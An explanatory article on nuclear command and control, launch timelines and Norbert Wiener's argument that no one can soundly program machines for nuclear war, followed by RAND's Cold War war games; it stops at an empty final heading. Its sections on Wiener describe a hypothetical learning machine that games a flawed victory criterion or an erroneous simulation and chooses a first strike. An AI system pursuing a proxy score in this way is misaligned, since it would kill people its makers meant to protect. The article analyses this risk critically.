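# Nuclear war without experts: human judgement and automation in nuclear decisions

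## How a nuclear attack is detected and a launch ordered

Nuclear command and control is the set of people, procedures, sensors and communications through which a state detects an attack and orders, or withholds, the use of nuclear weapons. Nine states have these weapons: the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945, and no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since. In a lecture in December 1959 and in texts from 1964, the American mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), argued that nobody is an expert in a war in which both sides use nuclear weapons, because nobody has experienced one. He concluded that nobody can soundly program a machine to make decisions in such a war.

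Machines do much of the work between the first sign of an attack and a launch, and people have only minutes to do the rest. The American arrangements are the easiest to follow. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026) found that the United States publishes far more about its command structure than China or India does.

### From the first warning to the launch

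The American system consists of perhaps 250 separate ground, air and space systems, according to estimates in the *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing paper by the Congressional Research Service, the research staff of the US Congress. A warning starts with satellites, whose infrared sensors detect the heat of a rocket engine, which burns for the first four to seven minutes of a long-range missile's flight. Each detection goes at once to warning teams at several centres, including NORAD, the joint US–Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, and Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces.

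The teams must judge whether the signal is real. According to *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019), they report no, medium or high confidence that nuclear missiles threaten North America, and a medium or high rating sends the warning on to the president. A few minutes later the missiles come within range of large ground radars, which give a second, independent reading. The military calls this principle "dual phenomenology", meaning that the assessment draws on two sources that work by different physics, such as infrared and radar. The reasoning is that a fault or trick of the light that affects one sensor is unlikely to produce a matching false signal in the other at the same moment.

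Meanwhile, officers assemble an emergency conference by telephone or video. It should include the president, the secretary of defence, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the country's most senior military officer) and several other commanders. The head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat, the possible responses and their consequences, chiefly how many Russian civilians each would kill, and recommends a response. In practice the conference may be much smaller. Blair wrote in Arms Control Today's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* that during exercises and real alerts, some over North Korean missiles, the call often failed to reach key advisers in time. Sometimes none of them joined, which left only the president and the head of Strategic Command on the line.

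Only the president can give the order. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* traces this "sole authority" to a 1948 National Security Council document. According to a Congressional Research Service paper on launch authority, the president needs nobody's agreement, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule him. Officers must obey legal orders. If they doubted that an order was legal, this would be more likely to lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal.

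A military aide who is always near the president carries a briefcase, the "football", which reportedly contains a book of prepared war plans. The president chooses a plan or, if time permits, asks Strategic Command to prepare an alternative, and proves his identity to the Pentagon with codes from a card. The Pentagon's war room then turns the choice into a launch order, a coded message about half the length of a tweet, and transmits it to the submarine, bomber and missile crews. The crews check the message against codes they hold. The land-based missile crews set the targets, unlock the missiles and send the launch signal. Lewis points out in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?* that the president cannot cancel the order afterwards, even if the warning turns out to be false.

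### How many minutes remain for the decision

The Congressional Research Service puts the flight time at about 30 minutes for a missile fired from Russian territory and perhaps half that for one fired from a submarine near the American coast. All the steps described above have to be completed within that time if American missiles are to launch before the attack lands.

Blair's timeline is the most detailed public breakdown of a land-based attack. It is one outsider's unofficial estimate, but he knew the system well. Jacobson (2018), in *Q&A*, records that Blair was a launch officer for Minuteman missiles, the American land-based type, from 1972 to 1974 and later wrote a highly classified study of the command system for a congressional office.

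| Minutes after the Russian launch | What happens | Minutes used |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | A satellite detects the missile at about minute 1; warning teams report their first level of confidence by minute 4 | 4 |
| 4–9 | Officers notify the president and call advisers into the conference | 5 |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president and recommends a response | 1 |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates; ground radars detect the missiles between minutes 10 and 15 | 7 |
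| 17–20 | The president gives the order and proves his identity; the war room encodes and transmits it | 3 |
| 20–22 | Crews authenticate the order, unlock the missiles and send launch signals | 2 |
| 22–27 | The land-based missiles leave their silos in a five-minute salvo | 5 |
| 27–30 | The first Russian warheads detonate | – |

The first warheads arrive at minute 27. Detection, notification and briefing take ten minutes, and transmitting the order and launching the missiles take another ten, which leaves the president seven minutes to decide. The radar readings arrive during those seven minutes, so the president begins deliberating with only satellite data and may have as little as two minutes to consider both satellite and radar data.

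Other estimates fall on either side of Blair's seven minutes. The Congressional Research Service cites analysts who say the president would have less than ten minutes. Lewis subtracts the time needed to establish that an attack is under way and is not a false alarm, and gets two to three minutes at best. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear dangers, subtracts only the launch procedures, which take two minutes for land-based missiles and twelve for submarine ones. That leaves at most 28 or 18 minutes respectively for warning, assessing, briefing and deciding together. The estimates vary widely because no such attack has happened and analysts must guess how long people would take over each step.

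A missile from a nearby submarine could leave the president no time to deliberate. If it lands after 15 minutes, and the other steps take the 20 minutes that Blair allots to them, it lands five minutes before those steps are finished. If the United States accepted the loss of part of its salvo and wanted only the first missiles to get away, the steps would take 15 minutes, which still leaves no time for deliberation. These results combine two published sets of figures and are not an official estimate, and real crews and officers might well work faster. But a president could decide in time only if someone shortened the assessment, the conference or both. The silos also lie far inland, so the first target of such a missile might be Washington. The Congressional Research Service regards damage to the command system as a more important reason for haste than damage to the weapons.

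### Launch on warning

Launch on warning means firing missiles after detecting an attack but before its warheads land. American officials prefer the term "launch under attack" and use it only for a launch based on evidence from several independent sensors. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, call this term misleading because the missiles would still be fired before any enemy warhead exploded.

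The pressure to launch so early comes from the silos. A silo cannot move, the other side knows where it is, and an accurate warhead can destroy it with the missile inside. A president who waits for the first explosion before deciding may have few land-based missiles left to fire. American submarines and bombers do not have to be used as quickly, because submarines at sea are hard to find and bombers can leave their bases during a crisis. In Blair's timeline, the submarines start firing at minutes 35 to 40, after Russian warheads have begun to land, and the bombers attack eight to twelve hours later. Without silos, most of the hurry in the table would have no military purpose, although the threat to the president and to communications would remain.

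The National Security Archive (2019), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, reports that hints that launching on warning had become part of Pentagon policy drew sharp criticism in the early 1980s, and that the end of the Cold War did not change the alert status of the Minuteman missile force. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, American forces are still ready to launch promptly on warning if the president orders it. The president can choose to wait, but critics question how free he would feel to do so. Blair (2018) compared a president caught up in the procedure to the conductor of a runaway train, and said the procedure might push him into "retaliation" for an attack that was not happening.

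Russia has a large force of land-based missiles and faces much the same pressure. Its president decides whether to launch, and outside analysts commonly say the country has a launch-on-warning posture. Su and colleagues note that Russia's nuclear doctrine of November 2024 includes receiving data on a ballistic missile launch among the conditions that bear on nuclear use.

In China the authority rests with the Central Military Commission, the party and state body that commands the armed forces. According to a study that Saalman cites, its orders would go straight to the launch units, bypassing the regional commands to save time. China promises never to use nuclear weapons first, but this does not rule out launching them on warning of an incoming attack. The US government believes that China may be moving towards that posture and points to its many new silos. Yang Chengjun, a retired officer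 of the Chinese missile force, has said that China can react "within a few minutes" and retaliate before the enemy's weapons land. China has released very little information that could be used to check his claim.

The prime minister decides whether to launch in Britain, and the president decides in France. These two countries have the least reason to hurry, because neither has missiles in silos and each keeps a missile submarine on patrol that should survive a first attack. Their leaders could wait until the warheads had exploded and still retaliate.

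Nuclear-armed neighbours such as India and Pakistan have far less time than any of these states. During their conflict in May 2025, India fired BrahMos cruise missiles, one of which struck an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said Pakistan had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead.

### Which tasks a machine could take over

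A machine could in principle do any of six tasks in this chain: detecting, assessing, advising, deciding, transmitting and firing. Machines already do much more of some tasks than of others.

Detection has been automatic for decades; satellites register the heat of missiles and transmit the data. During assessment, computers combine the readings from different sensors and calculate where the warheads will land, while officers decide how much to trust the warning. Advising is still done largely by people, who rely on plans written long before the crisis.

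As far as outsiders can tell, a person makes the decision to launch in every nuclear-armed state. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) counts just over half of those states as having said explicitly that they intend to keep it that way. People encode and verify the launch order, and machines carry it. Perimeter, a Soviet system for passing on launch orders after an attack had killed the leadership, was much more automated. People can still make mistakes when transmitting an order. Blair wrote that he knew of an exercise in which Strategic Command retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one. The crew starts the firing by sending a launch signal, and the missiles then leave in a sequence that engineers programmed beforehand.

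Most of this automation is older than artificial intelligence in the current sense of software that learns patterns from data. It is harder to establish what such software does in nuclear command today. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told Congress in March 2025 that his command would in future use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making", but he named no particular function. In December 2024 the Pentagon had announced trials of generative AI in fifteen areas, including command and decision support, but did not tie them to nuclear forces. Saalman also lists nuclear communications equipment among the places where the United States may be using AI for diagnostics, which is a very different task from judging whether an attack is real.

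The evidence on AI in early warning is thinner and not entirely consistent. Su and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that nobody had yet directly linked AI to the warning systems on which states would base a launch on warning, although several nuclear-armed states had explored the idea. Four months later Saalman, who co-wrote the earlier study, listed radars and early-warning platforms among the Chinese equipment that uses AI for decision-making and situational awareness. Her survey draws heavily on technical, media and industry reports because official documents contain so little information, and a radar that uses AI need not be part of the nuclear warning chain. India's diplomats have declined to discuss the subject with her. Governments keep the most important details secret: how much weight the assessment software gives to each sensor, how often it errs, and what appears on the screen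 of the officer who must state a level of confidence.

### In, on and out of the loop

Officials and scholars usually describe the human role in such systems in terms of a loop. With a human *in* the loop, nobody can use the weapon until a person decides to use it. Under the American launch procedure, for example, no missile leaves if the president does nothing. With a human *on* the loop, the machine acts by itself unless a person stops it. A Patriot air-defence battery in automatic mode engages incoming missiles while an operator watches and can stop it. With a human *out of* the loop, the machine selects and attacks a target with no further human decision. India, in a paper for United Nations talks in 2025, applied the phrase to weapons that carry out target "identification, selection, and engagement" on their own. The Israeli Harpy drone comes close, because once launched it searches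 for radar signals and dives on their source.

If the person hesitates, falls asleep or loses the connection, a weapon with a person in the loop does not fire, but one with a person on the loop goes ahead.

Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who helped to draft the American directive on autonomy in weapons, objects that "loop" falsely suggests continuous human supervision from launch to impact. The directive, which governs conventional weapons, avoids the word and asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment" instead. American officials still use "human in the loop" for nuclear weapons, and they apply it to all actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decision. "Informing" could cover the satellite data, the assessment, the briefing and the list of options, or only the last conversation before the order. Su and colleagues found that no state has fully specified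 which of these actions must remain under human control.

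## Wiener's argument that atomic war has no experts

Norbert Wiener's argument about nuclear war grew out of his thinking about machines that play games. In the late 1940s he sketched a method for making a computer play chess, and until his death in 1964 he kept returning to what might happen if somebody used such methods to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. He developed the argument in stages, and its best-known claim, that nobody is an expert in atomic war, came last.

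### From the chess machine to the nuclear button

Wiener (1950) wrote *The Human Use of Human Beings* for general readers and revised it in 1954. The revised text counts the chess machine among machines with "very sinister possibilities". Claude Shannon, the Bell Telephone Laboratories engineer who founded information theory, had improved on Wiener's design and suggested that a chess machine might be a first step towards one that evaluates military situations and finds the best move at each stage. Wiener took this seriously because government agencies were already trying to apply game theory to military purposes. Game theory is the mathematics of contests in which each side assumes that the other will play as well as possible. Wiener's biographer Steve Heims, who introduced a later reprint of the book, records that Wiener worked on predicting aircraft paths for anti-aircraft guns during the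 Second World War and openly refused military work after it.

At this stage, Wiener worried that Americans had plenty of "know-how" but little "know-what", by which he meant the ability to settle what their purposes should be. He expected that a decision-making machine that could not learn would follow its instructions to the letter, like the wish-granting monkey's paw in a story by W. W. Jacobs. In the story, a father wishes for money and receives it as a payment for his son's death at work. Wiener compared a machine that could learn to the genie in the bottle, since nothing would oblige it to decide as its makers would have. He gave the same warning about "machines of flesh and blood", meaning bureaus, armies and corporations in which people act as cogs. On that view, a war plan that a military staff writes years in advance can go wrong in the same way as a computer program.

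Wiener (1960) made the argument from missing experience in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, adapted from a lecture he gave in Chicago on 27 December 1959 at a meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. *Science* published the paper on 6 May 1960. By then he could point to a real learning machine, a program by Arthur Samuel of IBM that played checkers (draughts).

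Wiener gave his fullest explanation of how such a program learns in *God and Golem, Inc.*, a short 1964 book on cybernetics and religion. At each turn, the program lists the legal moves and scores each one on features that good players value, such as command of the board, mobility and the number of pieces. It multiplies each score by a weight, adds the results and plays the move with the highest total. After a series of games, it stops playing and uses the record to look for weights that favour positions typical of won games over those typical of lost ones, then resumes play with the new weights.

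In Wiener's example, the weights for command, mobility and pieces might be 10, 3 and 2 instead of 9, 4 and 4. To illustrate the effect with invented scores, suppose one move scores 3 for command, 2 for mobility and 1 for pieces, and another scores 2, 5 and 1. Weights of 10, 3 and 2 give the moves 38 and 37 points, so the program plays the first. Weights of 9, 4 and 4 give them 39 and 42, so it plays the second. The rules and available moves are the same in both cases, and only the weights learned from past games differ. After ten to twenty hours of this learning, the program could beat Samuel fairly consistently, although he was not a checkers expert and won again once he had practised.

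In the lecture, Wiener called it quite likely that learning machines would one day "program the pushing of the button in a new push-button war". Such a machine could not learn from real nuclear wars, because enough of them to train it would probably have wiped out humanity. The weapons would also have changed so much in the meantime that the early lessons no longer applied. The machine would have to learn from war games, as officers already did for much of their strategy. If the game's rules for victory differed from what the country wanted, he warned, the machine might well find a policy that won "a nominal victory on points" but sacrificed everything the country cared about, including its survival.

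In 1961 Wiener added a chapter on learning machines to the second edition of *Cybernetics*. He wrote that war games provide the only experience of nuclear war that is not immediately catastrophic, so people who rely on them must score them by the same values they would hold in a real war. He also changed his mind about the monkey's paw. In 1954 he had treated literal-mindedness as a fault of machines that cannot learn, but now he found it in learning machines as well. Practice makes a learning machine better at reaching the goal it is given but does not improve the goal. He added that people can talk themselves into calling destruction a victory, but should not expect a machine to share the compromises that let them do so.

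Wiener used the words "no experts" twice about atomic war in *God and Golem* (1964). The second time, he had been discussing machine translation. Nobody could write down complete rules for a good translation, so he proposed that an expert translator should criticise the machine's output and teach it as a schoolteacher teaches pupils. He thought that most uses of learning machines would need a human expert as arbiter in this way, and then reminded the reader that atomic warfare has no experts. The lack of experts mattered so much to him because an expert's judgement normally makes up for a goal that nobody can state exactly, and in this one field nobody can supply that judgement.

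In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview of 24 February 1964, U.S. News & World Report asked Wiener how anyone could program a computer for a kind of war that nobody had experienced. "You can't completely", he replied, but people were trying anyway, which he called "top-level foolishness".

Wiener had no proof that they were trying. In the interview he said he would be very surprised if nobody was considering it, and in *God and Golem* that he knew of nothing to contradict the assumption. *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (Hong, 2004), a history of the period's ideas about people and machines, gives some indirect support. It reports that the US Navy paid for Frank Rosenblatt's Perceptron, an early neural network, because it wanted a computer that could learn to cope with complex military operations. This is evidence that the armed forces wanted learning machines, but not that anyone meant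 to connect one to nuclear weapons.

### What counts as an expert

In the interview with U.S. News & World Report, Wiener defined an expert as "a man who is experienced" and said that no such man exists for atomic war. He was more precise in *God and Golem*, where he wrote that when wars were frequent, armies always had seasoned men who had fought under conditions that changed only slowly, and that these were the only true war experts. An expert in this sense has lived through an event similar enough to the next one for the experience to be useful. For atomic war, Wiener required experience of a conflict in which both sides used atomic weapons.

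The words "both sides" exclude Hiroshima and Nagasaki, although Wiener did not name the two cities in that passage. In August 1945 only the United States had the bomb, so its commanders did not have to consider nuclear retaliation, and nobody had to guess whether one explosion would lead to ten more or a thousand. Survivors, doctors and physicists learned at first hand what a single bomb does to a city, but not how two governments behave while they are destroying each other's cities. Wiener listed the effects of such a war that people could only guess at: the destruction of the cities, demoralisation, hunger, disease and other indirect damage. He thought the indirect damage might well exceed the deaths from the explosions and the immediate fallout.

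Military experience also includes knowledge of the opponent. Wiener pointed out in the lecture that Nelson and Napoleon judged their enemies by how they had fought before, whereas the theory of games would have had them plan against a perfect enemy. Nelson could be bold because he knew the continental navies had little experience at sea, and Napoleon exploited the rigid habits of the Austrian general Wurmser. No leader today has such a record of how an opponent behaves once both sides have begun to use nuclear weapons.

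The definition is demanding. Wiener's argument allows that a physicist can be an expert on blast, an engineer on radar and an officer on launch procedure. His claim concerns the war as a whole, in which all these things would interact with frightened leaders and damaged governments. His critics disagree with him mainly about whether analysis and war games, such as those of the RAND Corporation, can turn expertise on the parts into expertise on the whole.

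### The argument in steps

Wiener never set the argument out formally. Put together from his texts of 1960 to 1964, it runs as follows:

1. A learning machine improves by examining how its past choices turned out, so it needs experience of the activity it is to perform.
2. Real experience of war between nuclear-armed opponents would be ruinous, and it would soon be out of date.
3. The only experience left to learn from is that of war games.
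4. A machine that learns from a game becomes good at whatever the game's victory criterion rewards. The victory criterion is the rule by which the game scores one outcome as better or worse than another.
5. If that criterion is wrong, the machine can win on points and lose the nation.

Hence his conclusion that nobody can soundly program such a machine.

The conclusion requires both that the criterion could be wrong and that people could not correct it in time. People often program machines with imperfect goals, but they usually find the errors and correct them. A checkers program with bad weights loses games, for example, and its next set of weights is better. Wiener described ordinary purposeful action in a similar way. People compare each intermediate result with what they expected, and can turn back before it is too late. A nuclear war offers no such opportunity, because the criterion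 would get its first real test in the war itself, and there would be no later chance to use a corrected one.

The weakest part of Wiener's argument is his claim that the techniques of push-button war would change too fast for anyone to accumulate useful experience of them. They have changed less than he expected. The United States still keeps Minuteman missiles in silos, as it did in the early 1970s. But the argument mostly holds without this claim, because acquiring the experience would be just as ruinous.

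### How a game can reward the wrong war

An invented example shows how a victory criterion can mislead. Suppose a war game awards one point for each enemy target destroyed and deducts one for each of the player's own targets lost. A first strike destroys 90 enemy targets, and the enemy's reply destroys 40 of the player's. The strike scores 90 − 40 = 50, while holding fire scores 0. A machine that learns from this game will learn to strike first, however many people die, because deaths do not affect the score.

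Now suppose the designers deduct half a point for every million civilian deaths. If 5 million people die, the strike scores 50 − 2.5 = 47.5, and the machine still strikes. If 150 million die, it scores 50 − 75 = −25, and the machine holds fire. The machine strikes whenever the total deduction is less than 50. The table gives the strike's score for several deduction rates; holding fire always scores 0.

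| Points deducted per million deaths | Score if 5 million die | Score if 150 million die |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.2 | 49 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 47.5 | −25 |
| 12 | −10 | −1,750 |

The score thus depends on two numbers that the designers do not have. The first, the number of deaths, is a fact that nobody can learn without fighting the war. The second, the deduction per million deaths, is a value judgement. Even a person who had survived several nuclear wars could not learn from them how many destroyed missile silos are worth a million lives, or whether enemy civilians should count as much as one's own. Wiener's remark about experts applies to the first number, and his complaint about missing "know-what" applies to the second. His argument needs both points, because a machine with a perfect forecast of the deaths and a deduction of 0.2 would still strike.

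Designers might try to handle the unknown fact by averaging over the possibilities. Suppose they keep the half-point deduction and treat 5 million and 150 million deaths as equally likely. The strike then scores 11.25 on average, and the machine launches despite an even chance of 150 million deaths. It would hold fire only if the designers put the chance of the higher figure above about 66 per cent. They have no record of past wars from which to estimate that probability, so they would have to guess it instead of the death toll.

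Wiener offered a different remedy, which was for the programmers to include survival explicitly in the definition of victory. Otherwise, he wrote, the machine will pursue victory at any cost. In 1954 he had already distinguished between a preference, which makes a machine favour some kinds of behaviour but leaves others open, and a constraint, which rules some out, as the laws of chess rule out illegal moves. The designers could make survival a constraint by forbidding any plan in which more than 20 million people die, however many silos it would destroy. But the machine has to check each plan against its own forecast. If the designers have programmed in an estimate that a first strike kills 5 million people, the constraint permits the strike. The constraint settles part of the question of values, but not the factual question of how many people a strike would kill.

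Wiener expected self-interest to bias that forecast. He wrote that people who assume the least secondary damage and the best chances of national survival can present themselves as patriots, whereas a war that nobody can survive would leave generals without a purpose and missile companies without a market. He gave no evidence that anyone had distorted an estimate for such reasons, but the incentive he described favours lower estimates of deaths, and in the example a lower estimate makes the machine launch.

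### Speed, failsafe devices and responsibility

Wiener also had objections that do not depend on missing experts and would stand even if somebody found a perfect victory criterion.

The first is speed. Wiener argued that a machine much faster than its owners may finish before they understand what it is doing, so being able to turn it off does not make it safe, as people often claim. He compared the owners, who can reach the switch but don't know when to use it, to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand up because he cannot sense his body's position. His civilian example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. In a nuclear attack, Blair's timeline leaves the president seven minutes, and an automatic system could act well within that time.

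Engineers design failsafe devices so that a machine does little harm when it breaks down. These devices were fashionable in the early 1960s, and Hong mentions the film *Fail-Safe* (1964), in which the control box of the nuclear bombers is frightening. Wiener approved of them within limits. An engineer who knows that a failing pump should empty itself of water rather than explode under pressure can build it to do so. The method works against a danger that somebody has already recognised but does little against one that nobody has thought of, and Wiener considered it necessary but "most emphatically" not sufficient. For example, a launch system that does not launch when its cables are cut is safe against cut cables, but not against a badly chosen victory criterion, which can cause harm even when every part works as its designers intended.

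Finally, Wiener questioned why people want such machines. Some admire the machines' speed and accuracy, but he suspected another motive, the wish to avoid responsibility for a terrible decision by leaving it to chance, to superiors or to a device that nobody fully understands and everybody takes to be objective. His examples were castaways who draw lots to choose whom to eat and armies that mix blank cartridges with the live ones they give a firing squad. He predicted that the official who pushes the button in the next atomic war would ease his conscience in the same way. Wiener conceded that this motive is hard to establish in any particular case, and he offered comparisons rather than evidence. His argument also does not address whether a machine would decide well. But even with a better machine, once officials can say that the system decided, perhaps nobody will feel obliged to ask whether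 its victory criterion was right.

### Do machines that teach themselves refute him?

Machines can learn without a record of what people have done, although the first step of Wiener's argument seems to assume that they need one. In 1954 Wiener thought that the best way to produce a master chess machine would probably be to pit it against a wide variety of good players. In 2017 DeepMind presented AlphaZero, a program that knew only the rules of chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. It learned by playing against itself and surpassed every human player at all three. Other programs have beaten leading professionals at poker after practising against themselves, although a poker player cannot see the opponents' cards. Through such practice, a machine can gain far more experience than any person could in a lifetime.

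A machine could become the missing expert by fighting millions of simulated nuclear wars against itself only if its designers could supply the moves each side may make, the situation that follows each move, and the score at the end. For chess they can supply all of this exactly, and the game is the same in training as in a real match. Wiener wrote that a chess player may be in great doubt about how to win, but never about whether somebody has won. He compared contests that lack this certainty to the croquet game in *Alice in Wonderland*, in which the balls are hedgehogs that unroll themselves and the Queen keeps changing the rules. Nobody can learn a successful policy for such a game, because it has no criterion for success.

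Nuclear war is closer to the croquet game. Designers can list many of the moves, but they do not know what would follow them: how many missiles would work after an attack, whether the other government would read a strike on a few silos as the start of a larger one, whether officers would carry out their orders, or how many people would starve afterwards. Wiener met this difficulty as early as 1948, when the Dominican friar Dubarle reviewed *Cybernetics* for *Le Monde*. Dubarle wrote that human affairs resemble games whose rules are incomplete and change as the players react to the results, and Wiener quoted him at length.

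So the designers must write a simulation, and the machine becomes an expert in the simulation. If they have assumed that a first strike kills 5 million people, a million practice wars will make the machine strike more reliably without correcting that figure. Practice may make matters worse, because training selects the plans that score best, and a plan can score well because the simulation is wrong about it. If the designers have underestimated the fires that follow attacks on one kind of target, those attacks will seem less harmful than they are, and the machine will learn to choose them.

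Pilots practise engine failures in simulators, and what they learn carries over to real aircraft because engineers can compare the simulators with real flights. Engineers can also check parts of a nuclear simulation by testing missiles and sensors, but they have no real nuclear exchange between two governments to compare with the whole simulation. It is better to train the machine on many simulations with different assumptions than on one, so that it learns to avoid plans that work in only one of them. Like a failsafe device, this protects only against errors that the designers anticipated.

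Wiener doubted that machines would translate well without an expert to correct them. They now do so every day, having learned from enormous collections of texts by human translators. A machine can learn from a record where people have left one, and it can generate its own through self-play where the rules and the score are exact. Nuclear war meets neither condition, so although self-play refutes the idea that a machine must learn from other people's games, it does not supply the knowledge that Wiener said was missing.

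A stronger objection is that if nobody has experience of nuclear war, then presidents and generals are not experts either, and the argument so far gives no reason to prefer their judgement to a machine's. Wiener offered several reasons to prefer human judgement. He wrote that the brain can work with vague ideas that a computer would have to reject as formless. He was describing the computers of his day, and programs that converse and write prose have since weakened this claim. His point about feedback has lasted better. A person who is still deciding can notice that the stated goal no longer matches what anyone wants and give it up, whereas a machine pursuing a fixed criterion has no other standard by which to judge it. But Wiener's texts contain no evidence that people would actually do this in seven minutes, with a warning on the screen.

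### What Wiener would let a machine do

Wiener accepted the use of computers in military affairs. When U.S. News & World Report asked whether they were necessary for military decisions, he said yes, and added that people could use them very unwisely. In the 1961 chapter he had granted that some mechanisation, like that of checkers, was possible even for atomic war. In *God and Golem* he recommended combining people and machines and giving each the work that suits it. A diagnostic machine, for instance, might pick out signs for the doctor to consider but should not complete the diagnosis alone.

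Wiener had heard people call for machines that would tell them when to push the nuclear button. He told the magazine that they needed systems that show what happens if they push it "under a lot of different circumstances", and above all systems that "tell us when not to push the button".

Under this proposal, the machine does not need a victory criterion, because it can report deaths, destroyed targets and surviving forces separately and leave the weighing to the person who decides. Predicting the consequences of a launch does require the same missing facts as ordering one, so the proposal seems at first to conflict with his own argument. But an advising machine can run the calculation under many assumptions. In the example above, a deciding machine programmed to assume 5 million deaths would launch. An advising machine could report that the strike looks worthwhile if 5 million people die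 and disastrous if 150 million do, and that nobody knows which figure is closer.

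## Whether analysis and war games can produce experts

Because nobody had experience of nuclear war, Wiener concluded that nobody could soundly program a machine to fight one. The American civilians who made a profession of nuclear strategy in the 1950s were more hopeful. They argued that the same lack of experience left generals with no special authority over nuclear war and made careful analysis the best knowledge anyone could have.

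### The civilian strategists' case

The best-known version of the argument is a retort attributed to Alain Enthoven, an economist who led the Pentagon's systems analysis office in the 1960s. During a dispute with a general, he reportedly said, "General, I have fought just as many nuclear wars as you have." The line seems to have reached print through *The Wizards of Armageddon* (1983), Fred Kaplan's history of the nuclear strategists, and Matthew Connelly and several co-authors used it as the title of a 2012 article in the *American Historical Review*. Kaplan's book appeared about twenty years after the supposed exchange, so Enthoven may not have used those exact words, but the argument does not depend on them.

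An officer who had bombed Germany knew how crews and aircraft perform over a defended city, but he had learned nothing there about how two governments with hydrogen bombs would respond to each other. The strategists thought that on such questions rank should count for less than an argument whose assumptions and arithmetic others could check.

Enthoven gave an example in an interview with WGBH, the Boston public broadcaster. He recalled that American strategy in the 1950s rested on the beliefs that the United States was far ahead in nuclear weapons and that the Soviet Union and its allies were far ahead in conventional forces, particularly on land. A few people doubted the second belief. General Maxwell Taylor asked how the Soviet Union could have such a vast army when its population was not much larger. Enthoven's analysts pursued the question after Robert McNamara became secretary of defence.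 The answer mattered for nuclear policy because a government that expects to lose a conventional war has a reason to plan for early nuclear use. The analysts needed population figures and troop counts to find it, but no experience of nuclear war.

General Dougherty, a former head of Strategic Air Command, replied by comparing the analysts to someone who notices that a shotgun shell holds about 300 pellets and concludes that one shot could kill 300 ducks. Neither ducks nor targets line up that way, he said. This is a fair objection to a crude calculation, and it draws on officers' knowledge of how weapons and targets behave. But that knowledge gives them no authority on how the other government would respond to an attack.

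Herman Kahn, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, did the most to turn the argument into a method. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) and *Thinking About the Unthinkable* (1962), he accepted that history offers no close analogy to a nuclear war and proposed using simplified models, games and written scenarios instead, which could serve as artificial case histories. The analyst splits the war into smaller questions, such as how many weapons would arrive and how long the economy would take to recover, then varies the assumptions to see which conclusions still hold. One of Kahn's tables ran from 2 million dead and one year of economic recovery to 160 million dead and a hundred years. He wanted readers to accept that these outcomes differ and that preparation might lead to a better one. But the method cannot show which of them a real war would produce.

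### RAND's two Cold War Games

Many of the strategists worked at RAND, a research organisation in California funded by the US Air Force. Olaf Helmer, one of its mathematicians, described war-gaming as a substitute for experiments that nobody could carry out, such as dropping bombs on armies and factories. In the mid-1950s two of RAND's divisions built rival games, both called the Cold War Game. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (Emery, 2021) reconstructs them from RAND's archives.

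The mathematicians wanted a repeatable game in which they could test strategies, so they represented the world in quantities. Each player stood for a centre of power rather than a country, and together the players managed nineteen countries, each with an economy of five commodities. Over two weeks they traded, formed alliances, sabotaged one another, acquired foreign bases and fought conventional or atomic wars. They could see one another's boards. Helmer wanted political experts to contribute their judgement while the designers set up the model, but not during play, when the player should act as "something like an analogue computer".

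The rules set the losses from a hydrogen-bomb attack as fixed percentages. If nobody had hit the attacker earlier that year or the target in the previous year, the target lost 50 per cent of its capital, 30 per cent of its population and 30 per cent of its forces. Otherwise it lost 30, 15 and 15 per cent. A third line set losses of 60, 40 and 30 per cent in all cases, but it is unclear from the surviving record when this line applied.

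The players used these weapons readily. In one game the United States and the Soviet Union bombed each other in their early moves, and the player running an invented Middle Eastern power then occupied both. The final round covered about two years of game time and ended with the outbreak of atomic war.

RAND's social scientists thought the design ridiculous and made their own game, which they played four times between February 1955 and April 1956. The players were specialists on the countries they represented, and three senior American diplomats joined them for most of a month in the last round. Teams wrote down their governments' actions instead of choosing from a fixed list, and referees could reject a move as unrealistic, keep it secret or leak a distorted version to the other side. A separate "nature" team introduced events that no government controls, such as famines and the deaths of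 important people. The Soviet and European teams had to act as they thought their governments would, while the American team could try whatever strategy it thought best.

Nobody used a nuclear weapon in any of the four rounds. W. P. Davison, a RAND social scientist, wrote that the players acquired "a sense of crushing responsibility". Those who had called for bold policies in print became as cautious as the leaders they had criticised, and Davison thought the players judged real decisions differently afterwards.

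Emery attributes the contrast to realism. The social scientists' game engaged the players' emotions and, through them, their moral intuitions, although hardly anyone used moral language. The mathematicians' game reduced mass death to a known percentage, and its players launched casually. This explanation fits what Davison and others wrote, but the two games differed in almost every respect, including their players, rules and secrecy. Emery grants that it is uncertain why the mathematicians' players used nuclear weapons so readily. They may have been pushing the game to its limits.

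The damage rules may be another reason. Under the first two lines, a country that struck first could destroy 30 per cent of its opponent's population, while the victim's reply in the same year destroyed only 15 per cent, so a player who expected a war had good reason to start it. These rules date from 1955, and the round that opened with hydrogen bombs took place by May 1954, so different figures may have applied then. The social scientists' instructions encouraged restraint, because teams had to imitate their governments and no government had used a nuclear weapon since 1945. Two people who had each played a different game could have come away with confident but opposite ideas of how the Cold War might turn nuclear.

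### Restraint among senior players

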